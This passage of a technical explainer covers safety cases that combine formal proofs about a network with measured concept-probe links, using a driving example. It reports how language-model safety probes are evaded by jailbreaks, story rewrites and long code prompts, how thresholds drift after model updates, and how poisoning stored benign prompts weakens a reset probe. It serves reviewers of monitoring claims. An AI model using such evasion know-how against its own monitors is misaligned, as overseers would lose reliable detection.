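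A direct test can do this too if the engineers fix the 50 properties in advance. They count a bend as a failure if the network violates any of the properties there, and if there are no failures in 1,000 cases, the limit is again 0.3 per cent. The link has an advantage when the engineers choose properties after looking at the results. Suppose they consider 200 unrelated properties, each of which the network violates on 0.5 per cent of bends. On average, about one of these would pass all 1,000 cases by luck, and a claim that the network violates it on at most 0.3 per cent of bends would be false. A proof can't succeed by luck in this way, and the limit on escapes doesn't depend on which properties the engineers choose.

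Adjusting the condition to make each proof succeed removes the benefit. Shrinking S or raising the classifier's threshold can create new escapes, so each adjustment requires a new count of escapes, with fresh cases if the old ones were used to make the adjustment.

### Changing the head

If engineers change only the head, the classifier receives the same activations as before and makes the same mistakes. They can prove the property again for the new head and reuse the measured miss rate and coverage.

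This saves labelling only when engineers revise the head many times. A label such as "bends right" describes the image, so they can also test a new head directly on the old test images without labelling anything. But if they keep adjusting the head until it passes the same 1,000 images, those images become part of its training, and a perfect result is weak evidence about new bends. A direct test then needs fresh labelled images, while the combined claim doesn't, because changing the head can't affect which bends are escapes.

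The argument requires that the layers below the reading stay the same and that the concept be a property of the input. It generally fails for deception in a language model. Changing the head changes the model's answers, so people have to judge again which ones are deceptive. The model also takes each token it generates as input when generating the next, so a new head changes the later activations even if the early layers are frozen.

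### Activations that tests rarely reach

A test with 1,000 cases will probably miss a fault that affects one bend in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a direct test would need about three million bends without a failure. The proof rules out every fault that occurs when the classifier detects the bend and the activation is in S, however rare that activation is.

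Bensalem and colleagues propose a purely statistical alternative. They group recorded activations into boxes and use the labelled points in each box to estimate how often the network is wrong there. They also estimate how often a new input will fall into one of the boxes, but leave combining the two estimates to future work. If a box had only 30 points and no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 9.5 per cent. A proof's guarantee does not depend on how many points are in the box.

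This does not lower the overall limit, because a rare fault may occur on a bend that the classifier misses. The classifier and the head read the same activation, so the fault and the miss may well coincide, as with the snow-covered stop sign. Multiplying the miss rate by the failure rate would treat them as independent and give a limit that is too low.

The proof is most useful if the car's other systems can act on its conditions at run time. When the classifier detects a bend and the monitor raises no alarm, those systems can rely on the steering not being far left for that frame. A direct test gives only an average over all bends.

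Engineers can get much the same protection without a proof or a covered set by adding a simple override that blocks far-left steering whenever the classifier detects a bend. Far-left steering on a bend could then happen only when the classifier misses the bend. However, the override needs a safe command to replace the blocked one. A proof shows in advance that the network will not trigger the override inside S. It can also cover properties that engineers cannot check from a single run, such as the steering never moving left as the bend gets sharper.

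### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The 0.3 per cent limit is an average over bends as they normally occur. An attacker can search for a miss and use it repeatedly, so the chance of a miss on the attacker's inputs may be close to 100 per cent.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how such searches affect probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7 per cent of ordinary short attacks and 70.5 per cent of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt meant to get it past a model's safeguards. A better design, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 2.4 per cent of the jailbreaks but 42.5 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The researchers had chosen the thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms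 on ordinary traffic, which makes misses more common.

The proof does not depend on how inputs arise, so an attacker who wants far-left steering on a bend must either make the classifier miss the bend or push the activation out of S, where the monitor can detect it. A direct test does not restrict the attacker in this way. How much protection the restriction gives depends on how hard the classifier is to fool, and a miss rate measured on ordinary inputs is poor evidence of how hard that is.

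### A shift in the data

Conditions missing from the test can account for most of the sum. Suppose the 1,000 bends include none in snow, but 5 per cent of the bends in use are snowy. The test limits the miss rate to 0.3 per cent on the other 95 per cent of bends, but the classifier might miss every snowy one. The overall limit is then 0.95 × 0.3 + 5, or about 5.3 per cent, nearly 18 times the original 0.3 per cent.

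Such a collapse can happen in practice. Kramár and colleagues also placed attacks in very long prompts filled with computer code, and the averaging probe's miss rate rose from 13.7 to 99.1 per cent, probably because averaging dilutes a few high readings. A monitor that checks the averaged activation might not help, since the average could look like that of ordinary code. An attention probe missed 87.9 per cent of the long-prompt attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.3 per cent when its training included long ones, which made training cost 22 times as much.

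A shift can also invalidate the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent encounters malicious instructions, thresholds intended to give a 10 per cent false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 and 20 per cent.

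### Several concepts in one condition

If a rule's condition requires several concepts, the proof doesn't cover an input when the reading for any one of them misses. Suppose the condition has four concepts, and engineers have tested each reading on 1,000 separate cases without a miss. Each test gives, with 95 per cent confidence, an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the miss rate. The four limits add up to 1.2 per cent, even if the misses are unrelated, and the confidence that all four hold may be only 80 per cent.

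It is better to test the whole condition on 1,000 cases in which all four concepts are present. This gives a limit of 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The test also accounts for concepts that are harder to detect together. For example, a classifier for "red" might work on most signs but fail on octagonal ones. However, cases with all four concepts may be hard to find.

Negation changes which errors matter. Suppose the condition is "a pedestrian is present and is not on the pavement". If the reading for "on the pavement" gives a false alarm when a pedestrian is in the road, the condition is not met and the proof does not cover that case. The engineers therefore have to limit misses in the reading for "a pedestrian is present" and false alarms in the reading for "on the pavement".

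### Retraining

The parts of the combined claim depend on different parts of the system, so a change may affect only some of them.

| What changes | Proof | Miss rate | Coverage of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head | Repeat | Keep | Keep |
| Only the layers below the reading | Keep | Measure again | Measure again |
| Classifier or threshold | Repeat | Measure again | Keep |
| Covered set | Repeat | Keep | Measure again |
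| Conditions of use | Keep | Measure again | Measure again |

Retraining usually changes all the layers, so engineers must repeat everything. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four concepts on two language models, updated the models and ran the old probes on the new activations. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, it fell that much in only 1 to 3 per cent. Newly trained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found clear damage after fine-tuning on refusals but not after quantisation alone.

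Some probes still work after larger changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of four models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

The combined claim depends on a fixed threshold, so it can fail even when AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts and then updated the models. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The fall is more worrying than the rises, because a probe that flags fewer benign prompts may also be missing more harmful ones.

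Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts, which needs no new labels. The reset does not restore the limit on misses. Engineers still have to run the updated model and probe on labelled cases of the concept, and repeat the proof with the new threshold. The stored prompts also need protection, because when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts.

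Optimising a model against a probe can also break the link, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found with a fixed linear probe.

### Proving the link relative to a simulator

With a simulator, engineers can prove the link instead of measuring it. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the fact that a driving simulator receives the contents of a scene as settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. Let s be the settings, g(s) the image that the simulator draws and p the perception network, which tries to recover the settings from the image. The property to prove is

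‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ ε for every s,

where ε is the largest error allowed. The settings define the concept, so nobody has to label an image.

Engineers can then prove properties of the rest of the driving system separately. For example, if perception always locates a pedestrian to within half a metre, they can prove that the planner avoids every position within half a metre of the reported one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that one proof about perception can serve several planners, such as those for countries with different traffic rules. As with a validated link, engineers do the hardest part only once. Unlike a validated link, the proof about perception has no miss rate, because it covers every image the simulator can draw.

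On real roads, the uncertainty is in the simulator instead of the classifier. Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask for images that are realistic and cover sufficiently varied situations, but a verifier cannot check either requirement. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily like a real one, and call for a rigorous argument that the difference has been eliminated. As with the learned decoder of Serrano and colleagues, the proof would need to cover a margin around the generated images wide enough to include real ones. Engineers would have to measure that margin on real photographs of known scenes, so they would again need labels, and the measurement would again have sampling error.

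The method is also far from handling a real simulator, because the verifier needs a mathematical description of everything the simulator does. *CAMUS* gives an example with small black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must change direction if the lower half contains one. The "simulator" here is only the rule that each pixel is 0 or 1. The paper leaves experimental results to a later version. For deception, there is no comparable simulator that takes a model's beliefs and intentions as settings.

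### Stating the claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should state the proved and measured parts separately, because they can fail for different reasons. For the made-up driving example, the claim could read:

- Proof: for every activation in S at the chosen layer, if the classifier's score is at least t, the network does not steer far left. The record identifies the network file, the classifier, S, t and the verifier.
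- Measurement: in 1,000 strong right-hand bends, each from a different road, the classifier missed none and 20 activations lay outside S. Two people labelled the images without seeing the classifier's output. The roads were dry or wet, and none had snow.
- Combined claim: on dry and wet roads like those in the test, with 95 per cent confidence, the network steers far left on at most 2.9 per cent of strong right-hand bends. If every alarm leads to a safe response, at most 0.3 per cent of bends lead to far-left steering.

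The safety case should also report the direct test on the same bends. If the network never steered far left, that test supports a limit of 0.3 per cent without relying on the alarm response. The proof then needs a separate justification, such as support for later properties.

Good ranking results are not enough to establish the measured concept link. Gao distinguishes three levels of evidence: that activations contain information about a target, that a probe adds to what an observer could predict without it, and that the probe's alarms work at a fixed threshold. None of Gao's four test settings reached the third level. In one, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

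### Questions for a reviewer

- What do the labels mark, and could another person apply them and get the same answers?
- Are the network, probe, threshold and covered set in the proof identical to those in use?
- How many real inputs have activations in the covered set and meet the condition? If there are none, the proof may be empty.
- How did people find the test cases, and could their method have left out the ones that the probe misses?
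- How many of the cases are independent? Frames from one journey, or several attempts at one task, may count as only one.
- What are the miss rate and the share outside the covered set among cases where the concept is present? A small share of all inputs may only mean that the concept is rare.
- Did anyone use the test cases to choose the probe, the threshold or the covered set?
- Which conditions of use are missing from the test, and what would the limit be if the probe missed every case in them?
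- Can anyone choose inputs in order to cause a failure, and has someone with the same access tried to fool the probe?
- What does the system do after an alarm, how often will alarms occur, and how often does the response fail?
- What has changed since the proof and the measurements, and which of them did the engineers repeat?
- What did a direct test of the output find on the same cases, and what does the proof add to it?
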